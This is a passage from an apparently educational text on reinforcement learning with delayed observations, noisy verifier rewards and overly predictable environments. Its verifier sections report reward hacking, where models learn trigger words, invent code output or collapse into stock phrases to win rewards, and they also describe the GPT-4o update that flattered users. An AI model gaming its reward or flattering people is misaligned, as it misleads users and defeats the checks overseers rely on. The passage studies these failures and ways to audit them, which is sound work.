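Another option is a *forward model*, a network that predicts the current state from the same information and passes its prediction to the policy. In *Can Hindsight Critics Guide Delayed Actors?*, López and Cruz (2026) report that both options raised the scores of the methods they tested on eight simulated control tasks.

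López and Cruz also tried to improve training while still giving the policy only late observations. Once an episode is over, a training program can look up the true state at the moment of each action. They gave these states to the critic, a network that estimates values during training and isn't used afterwards. On a pendulum swing-up task, this raised a standard method's score from 0.18 to 0.63, on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines results at delays of 0 to 16 steps. On a simulated hopping robot, the score stayed at about 0.03. Better training can help a policy make better use of an old observation, but it can't provide information about what has happened since.

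### Why predictable games hide the problem

If nothing in the environment is random, the last observation and the actions sent since then determine the current state exactly. In theory, the best policy then does as well with a delay as without one. Wikman and colleagues contrast this with a game in which someone tosses a fair coin every turn and the agent earns a point for naming the face that is showing. An agent that sees the coin immediately is always right, but one that sees it a turn late is right half the time, and remembering its past actions doesn't help.

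Wikman and colleagues measured how randomness changes the effect of delay on BPQL, a method designed for constant delays. On a simulated humanoid task, BPQL scored 5,207 with a delay of 18 steps and no randomness. When they added small random errors to the actions, with a standard deviation of 2.5% of each action's range, it scored 1,692. With a delay of 3 steps, the same errors made almost no difference. On a running task without randomness, lengthening the delay from 3 to 21 steps cut the score by 29%. With errors of 20%, the same increase in delay cut the score by 64%. A simulator with no randomness can therefore make a policy look much more tolerant of delay than it will be in a noisy environment.

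*Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026), which studies robot policies that take time to compute their actions, gives a mathematical limit on the damage. For an agent that chooses k actions at a time and observes the world d steps late, the value lost by ordinary value-based learning is at most

ω / (1 − γ^(k − d))

where γ is the discount and ω measures how much the delay costs an ideal policy. If ω is small, as in a predictable environment, ordinary learning can still work well. The guarantee weakens as the delay approaches the number of actions chosen at a time. With a discount of 0.99 and ten actions at a time, the multiplier on ω is about 13 for a delay of 2 steps and about 50 for a delay of 8.

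### Training with the delay present

In *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) compared the different kinds of delay on four simulated control tasks. In one, the agent swung a pole upright on a moving cart, and in the others it walked with a two-legged, four-legged or humanoid body. They trained two leading methods of the time, D4PG and DMPO, for 30,000 episodes per run. They delayed actions and observations by 0 to 20 steps, and rewards by 0 to 100 steps.

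Late actions and late observations did similar damage, as expected if only the total delay matters. Both methods were less sensitive to late rewards, and on most tasks the reward delay had to reach about 100 steps before performance dropped significantly. The exception was the humanoid, whose performance also fell quickly with late rewards. The researchers' explanation is that training can eventually credit a late reward to the right action, although this is harder on complicated tasks.

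These agents tolerated much longer reward delays than the *Doom* agents described earlier, which scored almost nothing when rewards came 32 steps late. One likely reason is that a steady walk earns a similar reward at every step, so a late reward still roughly matches what the agent is doing when it arrives. In *Doom*, by contrast, the reward for a health kit comes from a single event.

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained and tested each agent under the same delay. Their results therefore show how hard it is to learn with a delay, not how a policy trained without one performs when a delay is added.

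They also combined delays with other common problems: random errors in actions and observations, sensors that stuck or dropped out, irrelevant inputs, and bodies whose dimensions or joints varied between episodes. For the easy version, they chose settings at which the agents had still come close to their best scores when they faced each problem alone. Because action and observation delays add up, even this version had a control delay of six steps. D4PG's average scores, out of a possible 1,000, were as follows:

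| Version | Action delay + observation delay | Reward delay | Pole on cart | Two-legged walker | Four-legged walker | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added problems | 0 + 0 | 0 | 860 | 983 | 999 | 934 |
| Easy | 3 + 3 | 10 | 482 | 514 | 788 | 103 |
| Medium | 6 + 6 | 20 | 175 | 75 | 268 | 1 |
| Hard | 9 + 9 | 40 | 108 | 60 | 281 | 1 |

DMPO did no better on the easy version, and its humanoid score fell to 1 there. Every problem was present at once, so it's impossible to tell from these scores how much of the loss came from delay. But they do show that passing a separate test for each problem is weak evidence that an agent can handle them together. Neither method included anything specifically to handle delay, and researchers have since developed several methods that do.

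### Meeting the delay after training

In *Mind the Execution Gap*, Wen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the case that the 2020 experiments left out. They used TD-MPC2, a method that learns a model of its environment and uses it to compare possible sequences of actions. They trained agents to control a simulated two-legged walker with no delay, a fixed delay of two steps, or random delays, then tested each agent under all three conditions.

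| Training delay | Tested with no delay | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 965 | 603 | 306 | 194 | 290 |
| Fixed, 2 steps | 118 | 373 | 512 | 379 | 89 |
| Random | 896 | 812 | 558 | 337 | 313 |

Agents trained without delay lost more than a third of their score when a single step of delay was added. Agents trained with two steps of delay did even worse when the delay was removed, because they had learned to choose actions for a situation two steps ahead. A faster computer could therefore break a policy that was working well. The simplest protection is to hold back each action so that the total delay stays the same. Training on random delays lowered scores only a little when there was no delay. It did better than training on a fixed delay when tested at one and two steps, and slightly worse at three.

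TD-MPC2 fails partly because its predictions assume that commands take effect at once. It normally plans several actions but sends only the first. Wen and colleagues made it send the whole plan, which the controlled machine follows until a newer one arrives. Under random delays, this change raised the score of agents trained without delay from 290 to 790, but under a constant three-step delay it lowered their score from 194 to 84. For agents trained with a two-step delay, the drop was larger, from 512 to 39 at that same delay. The researchers think the agents were compensating for the delay twice.

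### Delays that vary and that the agent can't observe

An agent sending commands over a network often doesn't know how long the next one will take to arrive. Engineers can make the delay constant by holding every action until the longest expected delay has passed, but most actions then take effect much later than they could. Wikman and colleagues measured the round trip over WiFi in a university library at a busy time, sending a packet every 8 ms. The median delay was one step and the mean was 2.8, but the 99th percentile was 16 and the longest was 49. An agent that allowed for 16 steps would nearly always act on older information than necessary.

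In ACDA, a method first released in 2025, the agent sends the machine a table of actions instead of one action, with each row for a different arrival time. If the table arrives after three steps, the machine uses the third row, which the agent chose for the situation it expected three steps after its observation. The machine continues through the later entries in that row if no newer table arrives. To predict each situation, the agent has to guess which of its earlier commands will take effect before then, so it assumes that they took as long to arrive as the current table will.

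The researchers replayed the library delays in five simulated tasks, with 5% random errors in the actions. They compared ACDA with six alternatives, including SAC, a standard method that acted directly on the late observations.

| Task | SAC | Best alternative | ACDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 168 | 2,423 | 4,381 |
| Humanoid | 955 | 2,867 | 5,606 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,325 | 4,159 | 8,369 |
| Hopper | 616 | 2,825 | 3,203 |
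| Walker | 514 | 2,696 | 4,425 |

The comparison favours ACDA somewhat, because the methods built for constant delays had to assume a delay near the worst case. ACDA came first in 15 of 25 tests when those methods were also run with shorter assumed delays and their best result was counted. ACDA relies on successive delays being similar. With delays from a simulated queue, which fluctuate more, BPQL narrowly beat it on the Ant task.

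ACDA did less well when Wen and colleagues adapted it to three other control tasks. Under delays and lost or reordered packets, it averaged 44% of the score that TD-MPC2 achieved without delay, while TD-MPC2 averaged 73% when it sent whole plans. But ACDA scored only 41% without delay, so it tolerated delay well, and the gap seems to come from its weaker control of the bodies in these tasks.

Training an agent on a range of delays doesn't guarantee that it can handle all of them. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning under Random Observation Delays* (2025) describes agents trained on delays of 0 to 20 steps and tested on parts of that range. An agent that received only a stack of recent observations did much worse when delays were between 10 and 20 steps, although its training had included them. Another, which accounted for when each observation was made, remained stable. Some methods designed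 to handle delays still have difficulty with very long ones. According to *Delayed homomorphic reinforcement learning for environments with delayed feedback* (2026), BPQL performs strongly at short and moderate delays but degrades substantially at 20 steps.

### When the agent itself is slow

A language model that reasons before it acts can spend much longer thinking than any sensor or motor delay would last. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time*, published in November 2026, studies this problem in browser games that keep running while the model thinks. The game accepts one action per *tick* of 200 ms. To keep the game supplied with actions, the model fills a queue that runs while it prepares the next batch.

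Let L be the time between asking the model for actions and receiving them. The queue must already hold at least L seconds of actions when the request goes out, or it will run dry before the reply. The new batch must also last at least L seconds, because the model can work on only one request at a time and the next reply will take just as long. If P is the length of the existing queue and C is the length of the new batch, then

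P ≥ L and C ≥ L, so P + C ≥ 2L

The model therefore has to plan at least 2L ahead of its latest observation. For a response time of 3 seconds, that is 6 seconds, or 30 ticks. The actions for the first 15 ticks are already in the queue and can't change, and the model chooses the actions for the next 15.

The same reasoning gives the agent's reaction time. If an obstacle appears just before a request, the agent can first respond 3 seconds later. If it appears just after a request, the agent has to wait up to 3 seconds for the next request, and then another 3 seconds for the queue to empty. An agent can't reliably avoid an unexpected obstacle that leaves it less than 6 seconds to react, however good its decisions are.

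The rule assumes a constant response time, but real response times vary. When the large model Qwen3.8-27B planned in batches of 3 seconds, 72% of replies took longer than 3 seconds and the queue was empty on 53% of ticks. With 6-second batches, 25% of replies were late and the queue was empty on 43% of ticks. Average progress towards the goals of 31 tasks rose from 21.8% to 26.5%, even though the longer queue made the agent slower to react.

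### Training on a clock that stops

The researchers also trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-2B, to play through the same queue. Training it to imitate 31,626 replies from the large model raised its progress on the 31 tasks from 5.1% to 17.7%. Reinforcement learning on the 395 training games then raised it to 21.8%, level with the large model using 3-second batches.

Delay makes it easy to reward the wrong decision. Suppose the model receives a request at 12 seconds and its actions run from 15 to 18 seconds. A point scored at 13 seconds comes from the previous request, whose actions are still running. The training program therefore recorded which request had produced each action, and rewarded a request with the change in score while its own actions ran:

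reward for a request = score when its actions end − score when they begin

It added the rewards of later requests, up to the next interruption, and compared the total with those from the same point in the sequence of requests in other attempts at the same game. An earlier version, which gave every reply in an episode the same credit, had shown no clear improvement. In the new scheme, the program couldn't distinguish a penalty from a hidden restart of the game, so it ignored every request after which the score fell, and the model never learned directly from losing points.

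The training clock stopped while the model worked, so every reply arrived after exactly 3 seconds of game time, however long the model reasoned. During the test the clock kept running, so replies that took longer than 3 seconds arrived late, while faster ones were still held until 3 seconds had passed. The median reply took 2.6 seconds, but one in twenty took more than 5.4 seconds, and the queue was empty on about a quarter of ticks.

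The researchers did not test the trained model on the same tasks with a paused clock, so we don't know how much this mismatch hurt its performance. A smaller test suggests that variable delays need not do much harm. In a simulated block-stacking game, a hand-written program completed the tower in 14 of 16 games with a fixed 3-second delay, and in 13 of 16 with response times sampled from a real model. The motion of the blocks is easy to predict, which probably helped.

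### Thinking between attempts

A model can avoid most of the delay by reasoning before the game starts. In the second half of the study, Qwen3.8-27B wrote a program to play each game and used recordings of the program's play to revise it between attempts. The program played without calling the model. One program for the number puzzle 2048 typically chose a move in about 5 ms, so its action was ready for the next tick.

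Across 170 tasks, the programs averaged 47.8% progress and the small trained model averaged 30.9%, but their budgets were very different. The trained model played one 3-minute game, while the programs had up to eight one-minute attempts, of which only the best counted. The model that wrote the programs was also much larger, and it started with a recording of the small model playing.

On the 31 tasks where the large model both wrote programs and played directly, its programs averaged 32.3% and its best direct play averaged 26.5%. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −1.6 to 13.2 percentage points, so the advantage could be small or absent. The programs' gains were also not largest in the games where speed matters most. On the full set of tasks, programs raised progress from 36% to 71% in puzzle games but only from 23% to 29% in platform games, and the small model remained better at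 *Tetris*. Much of the benefit seems to come from careful calculation and repeated attempts, and only part from faster reactions.

### Checking a policy against the real delay

Before relying on a policy, an engineer should measure the delay in the real system, add it to the simulator and plot performance against it. The delay runs from when a sensor records something to when the resulting action takes effect. Dividing this time by the interval between decisions, and rounding up, gives the delay in steps. An average isn't enough if delays vary, as the library measurements show. Replaying the recorded delays in their original order also preserves any runs of slow responses.

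Adding the delay to a simulator is usually easy. *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges* (Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) describes free software that can delay actions, observations or rewards by a chosen number of steps with a few lines of code. The simulator should also include realistic randomness, or the curve of performance against delay will look too flat.

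López and Cruz offer a good model for the plot. They tested delays of 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 steps, with 20 training runs at each delay and 20 test episodes per run. Their results also show why a score without delay is a poor guide to performance with delay. On the hopping task, SAC scored 3,247 without delay, while PPO, another standard method, scored 1,964. But PPO had the higher combined score over the whole range of delays, 0.095 against SAC's 0.034.

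The plot needs one curve for the existing policy and another for policies retrained with delay. If the robot, with its delay of 100 ms (two steps), behaved like the walker that Wen and colleagues tested, its existing policy's score would fall from 965 to 306. Retraining on random delays would raise the score to 558, and also cutting the delay to one step would raise it to 812. A camera and computer that together saved 50 ms would therefore raise the score about as much as the retraining.

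## Measuring errors in the reward and what they do to learning

A reward that arrives on time can still be wrong. Many language models now get their rewards from a *verifier*, a program or model that marks an answer right or wrong. A mathematics verifier may compare the final answer with an answer key, while a coding verifier may run the program on a few tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of the errors that verifiers make. For example, a checker that compares text may reject "0.5" because the key has "1/2", and some language models used as judges will approve an answer that is just a colon.

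A *false positive* is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts, and a *false negative* is a right answer that it rejects. Either kind can be random or systematic. A random error is equally likely for every wrong answer, or for every right one, so the policy can't learn to cause it. Random errors average out over enough attempts. A systematic error depends on some feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular phrase, and the policy can learn to produce that feature.

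### The cost in trials

Suppose a sales agent can open a conversation in two ways, and one leads to a sale 5% of the time and the other 7%. In a deterministic game with an exact score, one try of each option would show which was better. With customers, luck hides the difference, and the number of trials needed for each option is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

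where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of reporting a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For 5% and 7%, n is about 2,200.

That figure applies only if the shop records every sale correctly. If its records miss 20% of sales and show a sale for 10% of the customers who bought nothing, the recorded rates become 13.5% and 14.9%. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.4 and the results vary more, so the agent needs about 9,750 trials of each opening.

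More trials don't correct a systematic error. Suppose the weaker opening offers a free sample, and the till sometimes records the sample as a sale, which raises that opening's recorded rate from 5% to 8%. The weaker opening will then look better about nine times in ten after 2,200 trials of each, and almost every time after 22,000.

### Deriving J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what random verifier errors do to GRPO, the training method that compares several attempts at the same problem. Let a be the share of right answers that the verifier rejects, and b the share of wrong answers that it accepts. A right answer then earns 1 − a on average and a wrong one earns b. The difference is

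J = (1 − a) − b

A perfect verifier has a J of 1, and one that decides by tossing a coin has a J of 0. J is negative if the verifier accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. The verifier in the sales example rejected 20% of right answers and accepted 10% of wrong ones, so its J was 0.7 and the gap shrank from 2 points to 1.4. The scorekeeper on the five-square board who misreported one game in ten had a J of 0.8, so the gap between stepping right and stepping left fell from 0.5 to 0.4.

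GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the policy gives a wrong answer with probability p, the verifier accepts a share q of all answers:

q = (1 − a)(1 − p) + bp

The standard deviation σ is √(q(1 − q)), and right answers score J/σ higher on average than wrong ones. When right and wrong answers are equally likely, this gap is 0.7/0.497, or 1.41. With a perfect verifier it would be 1/0.5, or 2, so the noisy signal is about 70% as strong as the clean one. The percentage falls to about 45% when only 5% of the policy's answers are right.

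To get from the strength of the signal to the speed of learning, Rad and colleagues describe the policy by a single adjustable number, the log-odds of a wrong answer. An average GRPO update lowers this number in proportion to p(1 − p) × J/σ, so the policy learns most from problems that it sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. A small change in the log-odds then changes p by p(1 − p) times as much. Multiplying the two gives

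rate of change of p = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right apart from J and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, wrong answers become rarer until they disappear. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving, and if J is negative, wrong answers take over.

Rad and colleagues estimate that training takes roughly twice as many steps when J is 0.5. The slowdown can be greater towards the end of training. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth means extending training to about 3.2 times its length so far with a perfect verifier, but to ten times if the verifier rejects some right answers.

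The derivation makes several assumptions:

- The chance of a verifier error depends only on whether the answer is right, and each error is independent of the others.
- The policy gets the problem right at least occasionally, because otherwise it has nothing to reinforce.
- Training consists of many small updates, each based on fresh attempts.
- Nothing pulls the policy back towards the original model. Many training set-ups include a penalty that does, and the policy then settles at an intermediate success rate that depends on J, so noise lowers the final result too.

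### Testing the prediction on code

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python problems. They ran each program on a set of tests and then randomly flipped the verdicts at chosen rates. Training lasted 1,410 steps, with eight attempts per problem and five runs for each setting. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out problems at the first attempt.

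| J | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

Learning clearly changes direction at J = 0. When J was only slightly negative, training destroyed nearly all of the model's ability, although answers cut off at the length limit also scored zero and may have pushed J lower than intended. The evidence that noise only slows learning is weaker, because every noisy run was still behind the clean one when training stopped, and the experiment was too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up.

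The harm also depends on the type of error, not just on J. In the two runs with a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives, as the formula predicts. For a problem with a 12.8% success rate, J/σ is 1.56 when all the errors are false negatives and 0.68 when they are all false positives. Most attempts at a hard problem are wrong, so a given false-positive rate produces many more mistakes than the same false-negative rate. In the sales example, a J of 0.7 would require about 3,200 trials of each opening if all the errors were missed sales, and about 18,000 if they were all recorded sales that never happened.

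### Three studies with different verdicts

In 2025, Shao and others reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers on MATH-500, a standard set of mathematics problems. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) checked 20 of these "wrong" answers and found 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers, and in other cases the checker had marked an equivalent expression as wrong. They used GPT-5 Pro, a second AI judge and manual checks to remove the 16.4% of the data that they could not confirm as wrong.

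Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on what remained, scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than the same model trained on correct answers. It also scored 10.0 points lower on AIME and 8.5 points lower on AMC, two sets of competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded just for putting its answer in a box. As the share of wrong labels rose from 10% to 100%, the average drop in score grew from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

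They also studied human mistakes, and found errors in 372 of 600 tasks from BIRD, a dataset for turning questions into database queries. Five larger models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original tasks than when trained on the corrected versions.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on 374 simple Python problems. Each time a problem came up, the model made 16 attempts, and the researchers decided at random whether to swap passes and fails in the test results for all 16. The model's score, roughly the average share of tests passed on 90 other problems, was 0.487 before training and 0.890 after clean training. It was 0.884 with 20% noise, 0.870 with 30% and 0.806 with 40%. With only four runs at most of these settings, the 95% interval for the difference between 20% noise and clean training ranges from a loss of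 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared Qwen and Llama models on mathematics, science and graph puzzles. It replaced some of the correct answers with the model's most frequent wrong answer. In most cases, results stayed close to those of training on correct answers only when up to 30% of the answers were wrong. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% wrong. Llama models on those subjects, and Qwen models on graph puzzles, got worse results once half the answers were wrong.

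### What explains the disagreement

The type of noise explains part of it. Reversing all of a group's rewards reverses the training signal from that group. At 30% noise, about seven groups in ten push the model in the right direction and three push it in the opposite direction, so on average the signal keeps 40% of its strength. When the same problem comes up again, its rewards will probably be correct. A wrong answer in the key, however, causes the same error every time. Suppose a model answers a problem correctly in five attempts out of ten and makes the same mistake in three. If the key contains that mistake, the verifier rejects all five right answers and accepts three of the five wrong ones. J for that problem is −0.6, and further training makes the mistake more likely.

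Reward errors in individual attempts also lowered the score more than errors across whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues reversed the rewards for individual attempts at a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they reversed the rewards for whole groups at the same rate. Errors in individual attempts can rank a wrong program above a right one in the same group. Most of these comparisons rest on two runs or fewer, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

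Fixed errors aren't always worse than random ones. When half the group rewards were reversed at random, making J zero on every problem, the average score in the Python experiment fell to 0.355, lower than before training, with very large differences between runs. If half the labels are wrong instead, the other half of the problems still have perfect rewards. Zhu and Kang tested five modified versions of GRPO in that condition, and they ended 3.1 to 7.3 points behind clean training. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but an engineer clearly can't learn much from an overall error rate of 50% alone.

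Gupta and Joshi attribute the disagreement to the type of noise. This explains fairly well why Zhu and Kang's results differ from those of Plesner and colleagues. It does not explain Rahman and colleagues' results, because they used a model's own mistakes as the wrong answers, as Zhu and Kang did.

Data cleaning helps to explain why Zhu and Kang got worse results than Shao and others, since some of the supposedly wrong answers used in training had been right. It can't explain the Python results, where the researchers reversed test verdicts and had no answer key to clean. It also doesn't fully explain the Qwen models' tolerance of 70% wrong answers. If 16.4% of those answers were really right, the true error rate would still have been about 59%, higher than the rate at which the Llama models did badly.

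The effect of reward errors depends heavily on the model. Rahman and colleagues found that Llama learned wrong answers in mathematics almost as fast as right ones, and often reached a right answer through steps that did not support it. They then trained the base version of Llama 3.2 3B further on 52 billion tokens of mathematical text and on worked solutions. After this training, it improved even with 70% of the answers wrong, while the standard instruction-tuned version did not. The difference therefore seems to come more from what a model learned before reinforcement learning than from anything permanent about the Llama family.

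Prior knowledge can also make a model look more tolerant of noisy rewards than it is. Gupta and Joshi describe a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and reproduced the rest in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. In another study, random rewards raised the Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. A high score on an old benchmark after noisy training may therefore have little to do with the rewards. Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used Qwen.

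The measured effects are also closer to each other than the papers' titles suggest. With 10% noise, Zhu and Kang found a loss of 1.5 points, and Plesner and colleagues found a loss of 0.6 points. A team with a similar error rate might reasonably accept either loss. But it shouldn't assume that the 30% tolerance from the Python study applies to an answer key with fixed mistakes, especially when training a model that knows little about the subject.

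### How J can fall during training

J depends on the policy's current answers, so a measurement that is accurate at the start of training can soon be out of date. For example, a verifier might accept every right answer but also any answer containing a certain word. If 2% of wrong answers contain the word, J is 0.98. If the model succeeds one time in five, an answer without the word earns 0.2 on average, while an answer with it always earns 1, so training favours the word from the start. Once every answer contains the word, the verifier accepts everything, J is zero, and the model can learn nothing more from the reward.

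In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) built verifiers of this kind for arithmetic problems such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. When the word "Certainly" guaranteed a reward, the model started with that word and then gave mostly sound working, and its accuracy improved for a while before stalling. When the word was "python", the model wrote computer code and then invented the code's output. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% with "Certainly", 0.6% with "python" and 85.6% with clean rewards.

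Egashira and colleagues found that the difference depends on whether answers containing the trigger word are usually more or less accurate than other attempts at the same problem. Common triggers led to collapse when they appeared in less accurate answers, and to a plateau when they appeared in more accurate ones. Rare triggers that appeared in less accurate answers tended to disappear before they did any harm, because the model was still learning from its correct rewards.

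A lower error rate at the start can even lead to a worse result. In another test, the verifier accepted any number within a set distance of the right answer, and by about step 50 it was accepting nearly every answer. The researchers then halved the accepted range by allowing errors on only one side. The narrower range produced fewer false positives at first but lower final accuracy, probably because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

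False negatives were easier for the models to avoid. When the verifier rejected every correct answer written in English, Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, so the error only delayed its learning.

These errors were planted deliberately, but similar failures happen with ordinary verifiers. Gupta and Joshi describe a run with an AI judge in which 94% of the model's outputs turned into the words "Thought Process:". With a different judge, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers. Plesner and colleagues saw a milder failure when they replaced their Python tests with a small AI judge. The judge's rewards kept rising while the model's real score peaked at 0.704 and then fell to 0.652. With a larger judge, the real score peaked at 0.871.

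However, J doesn't always fall, because a policy can only exploit an error that it encounters often enough to reinforce. One study in the review used Python tests that let some wrong programs through. This raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on other problems did not fall, and the false positives did not spread over 800 steps.

### When users do the marking

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI says the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that user ratings can favour agreeable answers, and that its changes had together weakened the main reward,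 which had been limiting flattery.

Random errors in ratings, such as a user pressing the wrong button, average out over millions of conversations, but a general preference for agreeable answers does not. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effects, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

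OpenAI's checks before release missed the problem. The model did well on standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the model. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured whether users liked the model, which the ratings had already rewarded.

### Auditing a sample of rewards

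The most direct check is to carefully re-mark a sample of the policy's current answers and count the verifier's mistakes. Suppose the sample contains 200 right answers, of which the verifier rejected 40, and 200 wrong ones, of which it accepted 20. J is then 0.70, with a 95% interval of about 0.63 to 0.77. If only 5% of the policy's answers are right, finding 200 right ones by random sampling means marking about 4,000, so audits take the most work on hard tasks.

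Researchers should report the two error rates separately because they need different fixes. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500 in which a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.90. An AI judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, giving a J of about 0.50.

An audit can miss a rare error that later becomes common. If one wrong answer in 200 contains a phrase that always earns a reward, a sample of 200 wrong answers will contain no example of it 37% of the time. The team needs to repeat the audit as the policy changes, and to read the answers as well as count the mistakes. An extra audit is useful after a sudden rise in reward. The careful marking also has to be independent of the original reward. Checking against the same faulty key, or asking the same users whether they liked the answers,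 will reproduce the original errors.

A team can also use the careful marks directly in training. When Egashira and colleagues used a perfect verifier for one step in every ten, models that had stalled reached nearly the same accuracy as with clean training. Preventing the "python" collapse required perfect marking on every second step. Even then, in most cases the model kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working. Few real tasks have a perfect verifier that is practical to use that often.

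### Correcting for known error rates

If a team knows both error rates, it can adjust the reward r so that errors cancel on average:

corrected reward = (r − b) / J

With the rates from the audit, an accepted answer gets 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.14, so right answers average 1 and wrong answers average 0. The correction magnifies the remaining noise along with the signal and doesn't recover any lost information. When J is close to zero, a small mistake in the estimated rates makes a large difference. GRPO rescales the rewards within each group, which completely cancels the correction if the team applies it to the raw rewards, so the team has to apply it after the rescaling.

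Gupta and Joshi report a version that needs only the false-negative rate, estimated by sending about 10% of rejected answers to a second verifier. When the first verifier rejected correct answers because of their format, this version raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With ordinary verifiers, the gains were 1.2 to 2.8 points.

The correction fails when the error rate varies from one problem to another, because a single average rate then fits none of them. Zhu and Kang tested this version with half the labels wrong. Even with the true error rates, which a real team wouldn't have, it did no better than ordinary GRPO. On the database tasks, models trained with it scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on corrected data. The only remedy that has worked for wrong answers in the key is to correct them.

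### Marking more than once

Repeated marking reduces random errors quickly. If three independent markers each reject 20% of right answers and accept 10% of wrong ones, a majority vote rejects 10.4% and accepts 2.8%, so J rises from 0.70 to 0.87. In the sales example, this would cut the trials of each opening from about 9,750 to about 3,800 but raise the markings from about 9,750 to about 11,500. Repeated marking is therefore worthwhile if an attempt costs much more than marking it.

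Repeated marking doesn't correct errors that the markers share. A deterministic checker gives the same verdict every time it runs, and separate AI judges are less independent than they appear. One study in Gupta and Joshi's review found that nine leading judges carried about as much information as two independent votes, so a phrase that causes one judge to make an error may well affect the others too.

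A second checker is more useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Rule-based checkers in mathematics mostly err by rejecting right answers, so it makes sense for the second checker to review only the answers they reject. In one reviewed study, using a small model as the second checker added 2.6 to 2.8 points and increased training time by 6%. But every wrong answer that the model accepts is a new false positive, and the study did not report how often that happened.

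## Working out what a policy learns from a predictable environment

Even when its rewards are prompt and accurate, an agent learns only what its training environment requires. On the board where the counter has to reach square 3 and stay there, an agent starting from square 1 could either follow a fixed list of moves (right, right, then stay) without looking, or look at the board every turn and step towards square 3. If every step works, both methods earn the same reward, so training doesn't favor either. But if one step in four fails to move the counter, the fixed list gets it to square 3 only 56% of the time. The agent that looks gets it there within four turns 95% of the time, and within ten turns almost always.

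An agent in a fully predictable environment never has to react to surprises. Once it has learned what each action does, it doesn't need to gather information either. It doesn't have to recover from errors if it never makes any, and it has no reason to doubt a rule that has always held. The agent may pick up some of these skills anyway, but its training score won't show whether it has.

### Memorised moves in Atari games

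The Atari 2600 console had no source of randomness, and neither did the original version of the Arcade Learning Environment, the software researchers have used since 2013 to train agents on Atari games. Every game started in the same state, and in almost all of them the same actions always led to the same result.

*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) describes a program called the Brute that exploits a predictable environment. It records the action sequences it has tried and the scores that followed, then repeats the highest-scoring sequence with an occasional random change. In a 2015 comparison, the Brute beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

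Searching for a good sequence can still take a lot of time and memory. *Frog Soup* (2025) describes a search that copied a predictable version of *Frogger* at every frame to try each possible action. Getting one block further across the water took at least 1,320 extra simulated steps and 23 minutes, and the search for the next point ran out of memory.

Machado and colleagues' remedy was *sticky actions*. On every frame, there is a 25% chance that the game repeats the previous action instead of carrying out the new one. A memorised sequence that depends on 20 moves each taking effect on an exact frame has a 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, chance of working. An agent that responds to the screen is barely affected, because a new action takes effect a third of a frame late on average and the agent can still choose a different one.

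The researchers trained the Brute and DQN, a neural network that learns from the screen, with and without sticky actions. These were their average scores near the end of training:

| Game | Brute, ordinary game | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, ordinary game | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 | 0.0 | 32.2 | 31.6 |
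| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

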